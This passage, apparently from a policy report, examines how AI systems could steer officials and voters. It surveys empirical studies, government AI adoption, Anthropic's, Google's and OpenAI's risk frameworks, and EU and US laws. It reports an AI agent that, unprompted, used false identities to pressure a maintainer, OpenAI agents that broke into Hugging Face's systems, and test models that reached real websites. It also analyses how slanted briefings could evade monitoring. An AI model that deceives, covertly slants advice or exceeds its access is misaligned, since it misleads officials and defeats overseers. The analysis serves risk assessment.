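These rates are low, but Myers reports that ChatGPT has 1 billion users. If each user had one conversation a week, and the most common severe type occurred as often as it did with Claude, it would appear in about 770,000 conversations a week.

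These findings concern potential effects, because the researchers worked mostly from the conversations and could not follow users afterwards to see what they believed or did. Some users did later say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical work, so the study provides little evidence about how officials or voters decide.

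Two other findings bear on the arguments about gradual change. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over time, although the researchers couldn't determine why. Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly than other conversations. A company that trained its assistant on user approval might therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Christiano described this mechanism when he warned about measurable proxies.

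*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides better evidence that an everyday AI system can shift political views. In a 2023 field experiment on the social network X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to either a chronological feed or a feed chosen by X's algorithm for seven weeks.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several subjects, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalty didn't change significantly. The algorithm showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news organisations, and it led people to follow conservative activists.

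Switching the algorithm off did not cause a comparable shift in the opposite direction. People kept following the accounts they had found through it, so those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching an algorithm off. The result is a small example of influence that continues after its source is removed, but it is far from irreversible because users could unfollow the accounts at any time.

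We can't tell from the experiment whether anyone at X intended the slant. An algorithm that maximised engagement might have produced it by accident. The effect on users was the same in both cases, and they had no easy way to learn which was true.

### An agent that used false identities

None of these cases involved an AI system that set out to influence people for its own ends. The UK AI Security Institute observed a closer case in test runs in July 2026, when an AI agent, unprompted, used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so one who gives in can let hostile code through without anyone having to break in.

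People have used the same method successfully. In 2022, several accounts with apparently invented names complained that the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was working too slowly. He gave more control to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who in early 2024 added code to the tool that opened a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance after noticing that logins were slightly slow.

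In both cases, influence was a step within an attack. The pathway passes the own-choice test because the maintainer decides whether to cooperate, but it fails the no-attack test because the harm would come from hostile code. Defences against attacks, such as requiring a second person to review each change, also help. The institute's runs are evidence that an AI system can resort to deception without being told to. They don't show a system steering a government or an electorate, and in this instance one person's refusal was enough to stop the attempt.

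### How far governments rely on AI

A biased AI assistant can influence a ministry's decisions only if officials use it. Official documents show that many officials now have access to AI assistants. In January 2025, the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. One of them, Redbox, was designed to summarise policy and prepare briefings.

In June 2025, the government published the results of a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the last three months of 2024. They used it for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, though people often misjudge how much time they save. The trial shows that AI-written summaries and drafts had become part of ordinary government work.

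American agencies have also adopted more generative AI. In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that uses of generative AI at a group of agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors.

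The evidence about China comes from Anthropic rather than official documents. According to Axios, one Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write a manual on using AI in surveillance, and other officials used it to automate daily intelligence reports. Anthropic also describes a unit gathering intelligence on religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese operators had Claude score social media posts for political sensitivity and flag people as possible targets for "control".

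That unit is the clearest sign of the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the analysts who left can no longer question an order or notice a mistake. But it is only one office, and people still decided what to do with its findings.

None of these sources measures how many briefings an AI system wrote, how thoroughly anyone checked them, or how many decisions depended on them. A civil servant who uses Copilot to tidy meeting minutes appears in the same total as one who asks it to compare policies for a minister. The British trial could have recorded the difference by sampling finished briefings and tracing which facts and recommendations came from the assistant. Governments would need to do this regularly to report how much officials depend on an AI assistant's judgement, rather than only how many officials have one.

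## How AI developers assess the risk

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a written policy on severe or catastrophic risks from their models, but the policies treat AI influence over human decisions differently. Anthropic asks whether a misaligned model could steer a government. Google treats manipulation as a kind of misuse, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023 and stopped in April 2025. One AI developer's risk estimate assumes that government decisions depend very little on AI advice, but governments don't publish how much they rely on it.

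### Anthropic's pathway through governments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers how a model with access to an organisation's important work could make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with its systems or decisions, which the company calls sabotage. The analysis concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and describes eight pathways to catastrophe. Six concern Anthropic's own research and computers, and the seventh concerns other AI developers. The eighth is decision sabotage within major governments, where a model would steer important officials in order to gain more power or serve some other interest of its own. Anthropic thinks that, outside AI developers, governments account for most of the risk.

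Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That could include a lasting loss of self-government in which nobody died. But Anthropic measures sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of some other global catastrophe, and gives priority to increases of 50% or more. For example, if the chance of such a catastrophe were 2% (an invented figure), a 50% increase would bring it to 3%, adding half as much expected harm as the original risk. Under this method, decision sabotage is a risk factor for other catastrophes. Anthropic doesn't separately estimate how often a steered government might cause a catastrophe through its own decisions, which the 1% figure in the earlier model represented.

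The company rates most pathways by frequency, meaning how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, meaning how difficult the misbehaviour would be:

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
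| Copying itself to an outside computer | Low | High |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Moderate | High |
| Steering decisions within major governments | High | Moderate |

A high frequency rating is reassuring, because a model that has to misbehave often has more chances to be caught. Anthropic expects that steering an important decision would take many interactions with officials and their advisers, with the model choosing each time what to show them. If each slanted briefing has a chance *q* of raising suspicion, and the chances are independent, then

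chance that at least one of *n* briefings raises suspicion = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each of 300 briefings has a 1% chance of raising suspicion, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If the chance for each is 0.1%, the total is only 26%. The calculation also treats any suspicion as detection, but an analyst who notices that a draft omits a study will probably just add it. Someone would have to compare many drafts to see that the omissions all favoured the same side.

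Some important decisions might also take little steering. The minister in the laboratory example signs one order, perhaps after reading a handful of briefings. A model that slanted every briefing on inspections but nothing else would misbehave in very few of its conversations overall, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

### Three reasons for a low rating

Anthropic gives three reasons to think that Opus 4.6 would not steer a government, and rates the strength of each:

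| Mitigating factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| The model has no consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions | Strong |
| Governments use AI in limited and restricted ways | Moderate |
| The people running the system would have a fairly good chance of noticing | Weak |

Anthropic considers the absence of harmful goals largely sufficient to rule out the risk, because a model would need to pursue such goals repeatedly. Its evidence that the model lacks them comes mainly from general tests of the model's behaviour. It used only a few tests, which it calls "very lightweight", to check whether the model would behave differently in a government, so there is little evidence for its main argument in the setting where it matters.

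Anthropic separately tested Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to refuse fewer requests in classified government work. The tests found little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage. The model was much more willing to help with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes more than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic considers this largely irrelevant to sabotage, which is reasonable because sabotage means the model acts on its own. But an official who wanted help slanting a colleague's briefing might find Claude Gov more cooperative than the public version, and the pathway does not cover that danger.

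The moderate factor depends on government caution. Anthropic expects legislatures and other senior bodies to adopt new technology cautiously, especially while AI models lack a reputation for high reliability. That reputation may change quickly, partly because models improve. Better models would win more trust, as Barnes expected of assistants, and this would weaken the factor even if the models' goals stayed the same.

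Monitoring is the weak factor, because Anthropic can watch a government's use of Claude much less closely than its own staff's. It therefore relies on officials to notice "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". The writing and budget experiments give some reason to doubt that officials would, since many participants missed a slant.

Anthropic also says it can't fully rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an adversary plants in a model to appear only under certain conditions. It knows of no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely. But it sees little of how governments use its models, so it can't test them under conditions realistic enough to be confident of finding a backdoor. A planted slant would also undermine the strongest of the three factors, which concerns goals that arise in ordinary training.

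### The assumption that governments don't rely on Claude

Anthropic lists the assumptions behind its assessment, with an example of what would cast doubt on each. One assumption is that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model in a way that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that any language model had such a role in a major government that uses Claude would cast doubt on this assumption. Including other companies' models makes sense, because a government that depended on one in this way would be less cautious than Anthropic supposed.

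Anthropic assumes that governments rely little on its models until someone shows otherwise. But it has limited visibility into government use, and even less into classified work, so reliance could grow for years without anyone producing that evidence. It would be safer for Anthropic to require regular evidence that reliance is low.

Another item on the list might give an earlier warning. Anthropic would reconsider its assessment if it deployed a new model in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied but fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. A secret government project could easily meet that condition. Counting staff with access is also much easier than measuring how much a minister trusts her briefings. However, 25 engineers could watch a system closely and still not know enough about laboratory safety to see that its advice was slanted.

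If either assumption failed, Anthropic says its conclusions would be in doubt until it had investigated further. It would not automatically withdraw a model or limit what governments could do with it. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. Once AI systems have extensive access and enough skill to make serious sabotage plausible, a developer should make a strong argument that they will not carry it out. Anthropic thinks some of its models already meet that condition and that its February analysis provides the argument. It expects the condition to apply first inside AI companies and later in governments.

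### From the 2025 pilot to August 2026

The government pathway is older than the February assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, as practice for duties it expected to take on later. The table shows how Anthropic's treatment has changed since then:

| Date | Document | Place of the government pathway | Overall risk |
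|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Ninth of nine | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk report on Opus 4.6 and other models | Eighth of eight | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Report on Claude Mythos Preview | None of the six numbered pathways | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Risk report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Eighth of eight, with a new name | Low |

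Anthropic's pathway about governments moved from ninth to eighth because the company dropped one about leaks that would sabotage Anthropic. In April, Anthropic listed six numbered pathways and then discussed others, so governments no longer had their own entry. The entry returned in August as "Undermining decisions within major governments". Anthropic reworded other pathways that had used the word "sabotage" in the same way, so the new name doesn't suggest that it had changed its mind about governments.

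The rise from "very low" to "low" is also weak evidence about influence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers all eight pathways together, so it could rise because computer systems looked less secure, even if the estimated chance of AI steering a government stayed the same. The ratings also have no published numerical definitions, so the change might mean that the risk doubled or that it rose tenfold. As recently as June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 document from "low" to "very low" to match the more detailed discussion.

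The August analysis, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August and which covers events up to 15 July, has a more formal structure. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally in training into three types. One is misalignment that it already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations. The remaining type is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each type is a product:

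risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Influence is most troublesome in the last term. Suppose that two kinds of misbehaviour are equally likely and would do equal harm if nobody intervened. A model that copies itself to an outside computer sets off an alarm, and staff prevent 90% of the harm. A model that slants briefings sets off no alarm, and staff prevent only 10%. The second risk is nine times the first. Anthropic's argument that people will catch and repair harmful behaviour is therefore weaker for government decisions than for breaches of its own systems. Anthropic replies that outside organisations probably use its models less, and more cautiously, than it does. This again assumes that governments don't rely on them heavily.

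METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the pilot (METR, 2025) and, in March 2026, Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed both times that the overall risk was very low, although it questioned some of the supporting arguments. This agreement is useful because METR can examine Anthropic's evidence about how a model behaves. But METR has no special access to government ministries, so its reviews can't establish how governments use the model.

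The August report had less outside scrutiny. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review of these reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report and argues that it should next time.

### Can a list of pathways cover what is not on it?

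In February, Anthropic said that its eight pathways, together with others that involve similar dangers and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. The August report similarly argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi accepts that the list is useful but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest. He compares the problem to testing an AI model, where researchers keep some examples back during training because good results on familiar examples don't show how the model will handle new ones. Anthropic developed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against those eight is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a danger it hasn't considered.

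Anthropic's best defence is that its safeguards are general. A monitor for deception might catch a model deceiving someone for a reason nobody had predicted. The defence works for unlisted dangers that leave similar signs, but less well for influence, because a slanted summary may contain no false statement or forbidden action.

The list leaves out some kinds of influence. A misaligned model might steer voters instead of officials, or the directors of a large company that doesn't develop AI. When Anthropic discusses risks within AI developers, it mentions persuasion only as a way to support other harmful actions. For example, a model that had tampered with an experiment might convince staff that the strange results needed no investigation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a more direct scenario, in which a model relies mainly on persuading an AI company's leaders.

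According to thezvi, the August analysis also excludes honest mistakes, which Anthropic had partly included in February. The earlier description of sabotage covered models that pursue dangerous goals and models that "make more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Under the August definition, if assistants in many ministries gave rare accidents too little weight through poor judgment, this would not count as misalignment, however much harm followed. The narrower definition makes the argument easier to follow, but it leaves the unintended shift out of Anthropic's assessment.

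thezvi thinks recent events show why the exclusion matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in his view most of the resulting damage was incidental to what they were trying to do. He also doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had failed to notice that some of its own test models had internet access and had broken into real websites. Anthropic found this out only after the events at OpenAI prompted a review. These were overt attacks, which leave records in computer logs. If a company can miss those for months, it has less reason to be confident about noticing slanted advice in a government office it can't observe.

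These objections don't make decision sabotage likely. Nobody has reported a misaligned model steering a government, and frequent, consistent misbehaviour would probably leave some trace in Anthropic's tests. But the objections do show that Anthropic's "low" risk rating depends as much on what it chose to count as on what it measured.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google is mainly concerned about people who would use a persuasive model to do harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the single level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without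 generative AI.

Google calls this level exploratory, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still young, and says it may revise the level considerably. Google's definition doesn't specify how large a change is "substantial", or which contexts count. AI models have moved opinions by more than 10 points in experiments, but none of the participants were deciding whether to go to war. A much smaller effect on a defence minister making that decision could matter more.

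Google runs "early warning evaluations", such as its experiments on manipulative conversations, and sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If the model has reached the critical level, they add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's governance staff must accept that argument before an external release. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation.

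The framework also has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might evade human control, but not manipulation. A model that could distort a series of local elections, for instance, might do serious damage without triggering any of the framework's requirements.

Google also recommends how well developers should protect the weights of a model that reaches each critical level. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without its safeguards. The recommended levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, where a higher number means stronger protection:

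| Capability | Security level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A theft could do great damage, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
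| Speeding up AI research | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt |
| Automating AI research | 4 | A thief could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others listed |

Google sets the same level of security for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, but a lower level than for AI research. It argues that very strong security is expensive and slows innovation, and isn't justified when harm develops slowly and people can respond.

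The historical cases only partly support this. Changing a population's beliefs often takes time, but the Nazis reversed radio's effect on the vote within a month of taking control of it, and depositors can empty a bank in days. Google's second reason, that society can defend itself, has the same weakness as the case for resilience, because influence can damage the judgement people need to respond.

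Google accepts a version of that concern for AI research. It treats skill at AI research as a risk factor for many kinds of harm because such skill could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, and it recommends stronger security partly for that reason. A model that left voters and officials less able to recognise danger would also reduce that ability. Google could reply that manipulation has a smaller or more easily reversed effect, which is consistent with current experiments, but this is a difference of degree that a much more persuasive model could remove.

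Security against theft may be the wrong protection. In the ministry example, the malicious controller owns the company that supplies the assistant, so it has no need to steal anything. Google considers misuse by insiders but concludes that its ordinary background checks and access restrictions deal with it well enough for now. Level 2+ includes some relevant measures, such as teams that watch for insider threats and checks of training data for tampering. These might stop a rogue employee, but they would do much less against a slant ordered by the company's own leadership.

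When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable for release, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. This is sensible for a single decision, but it can miss the combined effect of many releases. If ten companies released equally persuasive assistants, each could correctly say that removing its own would make little difference, even if together the assistants had changed how a whole society gets its information. Anthropic's reports at least estimate both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved the same way.

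### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. On its four-level scale, a model reached "medium" if its content was about as persuasive as a typical news article or social media post, "high" if it could change strongly held beliefs, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that remained above medium even with safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained above high. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that the text version of GPT-4o had barely reached medium.

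OpenAI's old persuasion levels tied a modest, measurable skill to dramatic consequences that might not follow from it. On a literal reading, a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories might have counted as high, and OpenAI would then have needed to make it less persuasive before releasing it.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and removed persuasion from the tracked risks. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

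Persuasion seems to meet the plausibility criterion, which requires an identifiable causal chain from the capability to severe harm. The slanted briefing, the withdrawn inspections and the laboratory accident form such a chain. Nobody has seen AI complete it, but the criterion doesn't require a past case.

Measurement is a greater obstacle. Researchers can measure persuasion well, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A model's effect on people's opinions barely predicted its effect on whether they signed a petition, and neither result shows how much it could influence a cabinet's decisions. Persuasion probably fails OpenAI's criterion today, though better experiments with officials could change that.

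Whether AI influence meets OpenAI's severity criterion depends on the scenario. Bad advice can plausibly be part of a disaster on the required scale, as the invasion of Iraq suggests. But the criterion would not cover a country permanently losing the ability to govern itself if there were no mass deaths or economic damage. It therefore excludes one of the main reasons people worry about influence.

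An outcome counts as new only if the same kind of person or group could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Propaganda and biased advisers are very old, but a small group could not have afforded to hold skilled private conversations with millions of people in 2021. Persuasion therefore meets the test if the relevant outcome is the conversations themselves. The answer is less clear if the outcome is a changed government or a war, because people have brought about both without AI.

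The last criterion, that the harm be either felt at once or impossible to remedy, is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Changed beliefs usually take time to do damage, and people can change them back, which is also Google's reason for recommending moderate security. Persuasion meets the criterion only if the arguments for irreversible change are right, or if one counts the sudden disasters that slow influence can lead to. Deaths from a laboratory accident, for example, are immediate even if the bad advice took years to lead to them.

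OpenAI has a reasonable case under the criteria for dropping persuasion, mainly because current tests don't track severe harm. But this doesn't show that the danger is small, since a risk can fail the measurement criterion because nobody has learnt how to measure it. Google has responded to the same uncertainty by keeping an exploratory level and continuing its experiments.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Rules for users address some of the dangers better than limiting a model's ability would. For example, the Russian operators who ran a fake research centre needed little persuasive skill from ChatGPT, and investigating their accounts did more good than making the model less persuasive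 would have.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded a non-profit to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune at the time that downgrading the risk seemed a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, also objected, saying that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Radsch's objection doesn't address whether the harm could be catastrophic in scale, because a harm can be terrible for the people it affects and still fall below OpenAI's threshold. Etzioni's objection is more directly relevant to the framework, which is supposed to track abilities as they grow.

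Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI had to rate a model's persuasiveness before release, and a high rating could prevent the release. Usage rules, however, take effect mainly after release, when an investigator finds someone breaking them. Because they apply to customers, not the model, an investigator who looks for political campaigns among users will not find out whether the model itself has learnt to favour one side. The Model Spec helps only if someone checks that the model follows it.

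### The ministry's assistant under each approach

The three companies would handle the slanted briefings on laboratory safety differently. If a foreign agent had stolen a Google model and used it to persuade the analysts, Google would count this as misuse. If the supplier's owner had ordered the slant, Google's security measures would offer little protection, and Anthropic would classify it as misalignment that someone had engineered. Anthropic considers that risk low, partly because few people would want to engineer a catastrophe. But the owner might want only cheaper regulation and cause a catastrophe by accident.

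If the assistant had developed the slant in training and pursued it systematically, the case would match Anthropic's government pathway almost exactly. OpenAI's usage rules would not cover it, because no user would have broken them. If assistants from all three companies had merely given too little weight to rare accidents, none of the three approaches would clearly require anyone to act before release.

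| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A misaligned model working inside a government | A person who misuses a manipulative model | A customer who breaks the usage rules, for example by running an influence operation |
| What the company measures | The model's tendency to pursue harmful goals, with judgements about how governments use it and whether they would notice | How far the model can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Since April 2025, signs of misuse in customers' accounts, with no persuasion threshold in the framework |
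| What triggers action | Credible evidence that a language model heavily influences high-stakes decisions in a major government where Claude is in use | A model that crosses the alert threshold or reaches the critical level | A breach of the usage rules |
| What happens next | The company investigates whether its risk assessment still holds | Staff prepare a response and, at the critical level, add safeguards and write a safety case before external release | Investigators can ban the account and publish what they found |

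## How laws, official reports and expert surveys classify the risk

Whether a law treats AI influence as a severe risk depends mostly on how it defines harm. For example, an AI system could covertly bias a government's briefings for two years, changing policies without causing deaths, injuries or property damage. The European Union's guidance for AI developers covers this case fairly clearly, but the main laws in California and New York probably don't.

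### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can create "systemic" risks that spread widely. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's unofficial online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

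The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will enable "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods, particularly over several exchanges and where people "cannot reasonably detect such influence".

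The test case fits this definition well. Ministers are high-stakes decision-makers, the bias is covert, and the definition doesn't require deaths or financial loss. The output could count as deception even if every sentence were true, because the Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and a misleading selection of facts can do that.

The word "strategic" limits the definition. It covers a supplier who orders the slant, and probably a misaligned system that plans its briefings to get a particular result. It doesn't obviously cover many assistants that all happen to underrate rare accidents. Developers who sign the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, and the Code mentions democratic processes and the concentration of power as areas to consider. But each developer decides whether an unintended slant counts as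 one of these additional risks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess the four specified risks. For each one, a developer must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Code lets developers use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers aren't suitable, but not for manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so in Europe it needs a measurable tier for manipulation, even though it removed persuasion from its own main framework.

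The Code would still be a weak safeguard in the test case. It binds a model's developer, but not every company that builds a product with the model. If the assistant's supplier added the slant through hidden instructions, the Code would only have required the model's developer to consider that this might happen.

The rules on reporting incidents are also poorly suited to AI influence. Developers who sign the Code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. Two years of biased briefings might violate those laws, but they fit no other category on the list. The reporting period also starts only when the developer learns of its model's involvement,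 which may never happen if the bias is well hidden.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) wanted the list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. These examples would make it easier to check whether a developer had met its obligations, but a developer that tested only for them would miss slanted briefings.

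### The definition in California and New York

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

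- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but legislators then brought the law closer to California's.

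Both laws define a risk, which can exist before anyone dies, so the test case is not excluded just because nobody was hurt. If the biased briefings persuaded a minister to end laboratory inspections, they might create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths. The laws' list of conduct excludes the case more firmly than the death threshold does.

Slanting a briefing is neither help with a weapon nor a cyberattack. It might be theft by false pretence if the system tricked a ministry into paying a fraudulent supplier, but most bad policy doesn't involve theft. A lawyer could argue that a misaligned assistant that hid what it was doing was evading its user's control. That argument would be harder to make if the assistant's supplier had ordered the slant, because the assistant would then have evaded only the ministry's control, and perhaps not even that. The law might then not apply, even if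 the briefing contributed to a laboratory accident that killed millions.

Two other parts of SB 53's definition make it hard to apply to slanted AI advice. The definition excludes risks from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Every study in a slanted briefing may be public, and it isn't clear whether this exclusion would cover a harmful selection of public facts. The definition also refers to a "single incident", which fits two years of advice poorly. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Two years of biased briefings could easily be a course of conduct, though that draft still required a risk of death, serious injury or $1 billion in damage.

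The laws also limit which financial harms count. A draft of California's law analysed by the State Assembly counted damage to "rights in money or property", but the final law counts only damage to or loss of property. New York's law explicitly excludes falls in the value of shares. If false stories caused a run on a sound bank, its shareholders could therefore lose billions, and none of that loss would count towards New York's threshold.

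Both laws require a developer to report a model that deceives the developer, but impose no equivalent duty when a model deceives a minister. The reporting duty applies if the model deceives the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act works differently from the Code. It bans particular practices, whether or not the system involved is powerful, and has applied since February 2025. For the ban on manipulation to apply, all of these conditions must hold:

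1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the act's ban on manipulative AI as high, with some highly subjective elements. It also notes that the ban can apply without any intent to manipulate. According to the act's introductory notes, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a technique can qualify even if people are aware of it, as long as they still can't control or resist it.

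The biased briefings could meet the first three conditions, since the minister signs an order that she would otherwise have refused. Significant harm would be harder to show, because the notes mainly cover harm to health or finances, and two years without an injury would be evidence that none occurred. A prosecutor could reply that ending inspections was reasonably likely to cause harm eventually. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ban might not protect a defence ministry.

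The result depends on who or what caused the bias:

| Cause of the bias | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier orders it | Covered as harmful manipulation | Probably not covered | Covered if significant harm was likely |
| A misaligned assistant pursues its own ends | Covered as harmful manipulation or loss of control | Covered only if hiding the bias counts as evading control and the risk of harm meets the threshold | Arguably covered if significant harm was likely |
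| Many assistants share an unintended slant | Covered only if a developer identifies it as a further systemic risk | Not covered | Probably not covered |

### Anthropic's proposal for federal law

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for American legislation in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would require large developers to test for risks in four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these because it thinks advanced AI could plausibly enable severe, hard-to-reverse harm in these areas in the near term. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

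The proposal's list does not include influence. A misaligned model that steered a government might count as loss of control, and Anthropic's risk reports analyse that pathway. But the proposal would not require developers to assess whether a person could use their models to mislead a government. Anthropic warns on its *Policy* page that AI could "flood public life with misinformation". It also says there that it has supported both SB 53, which leaves out manipulation, and the EU Code, which requires developers to assess it.

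The fourth category, automated research, makes it harder to justify leaving influence off the list. Anthropic includes automated research because it could accelerate or amplify the other three risks, so it already accepts that a risk factor can deserve its own tests. Influence could qualify on the same grounds. Anthropic could answer that automated research is easier to measure and already under way. Anthropic also expects the list to change as people learn more about what advanced AI can do.

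The proposal's second part calls for governments to build resilience, almost entirely against biological and cyber threats. One of the cyber measures, wider use of standards that record where content came from, would help against deepfakes, but none of the measures would help an official notice that an AI assistant had left something out.

### Countable harm and lawful speech

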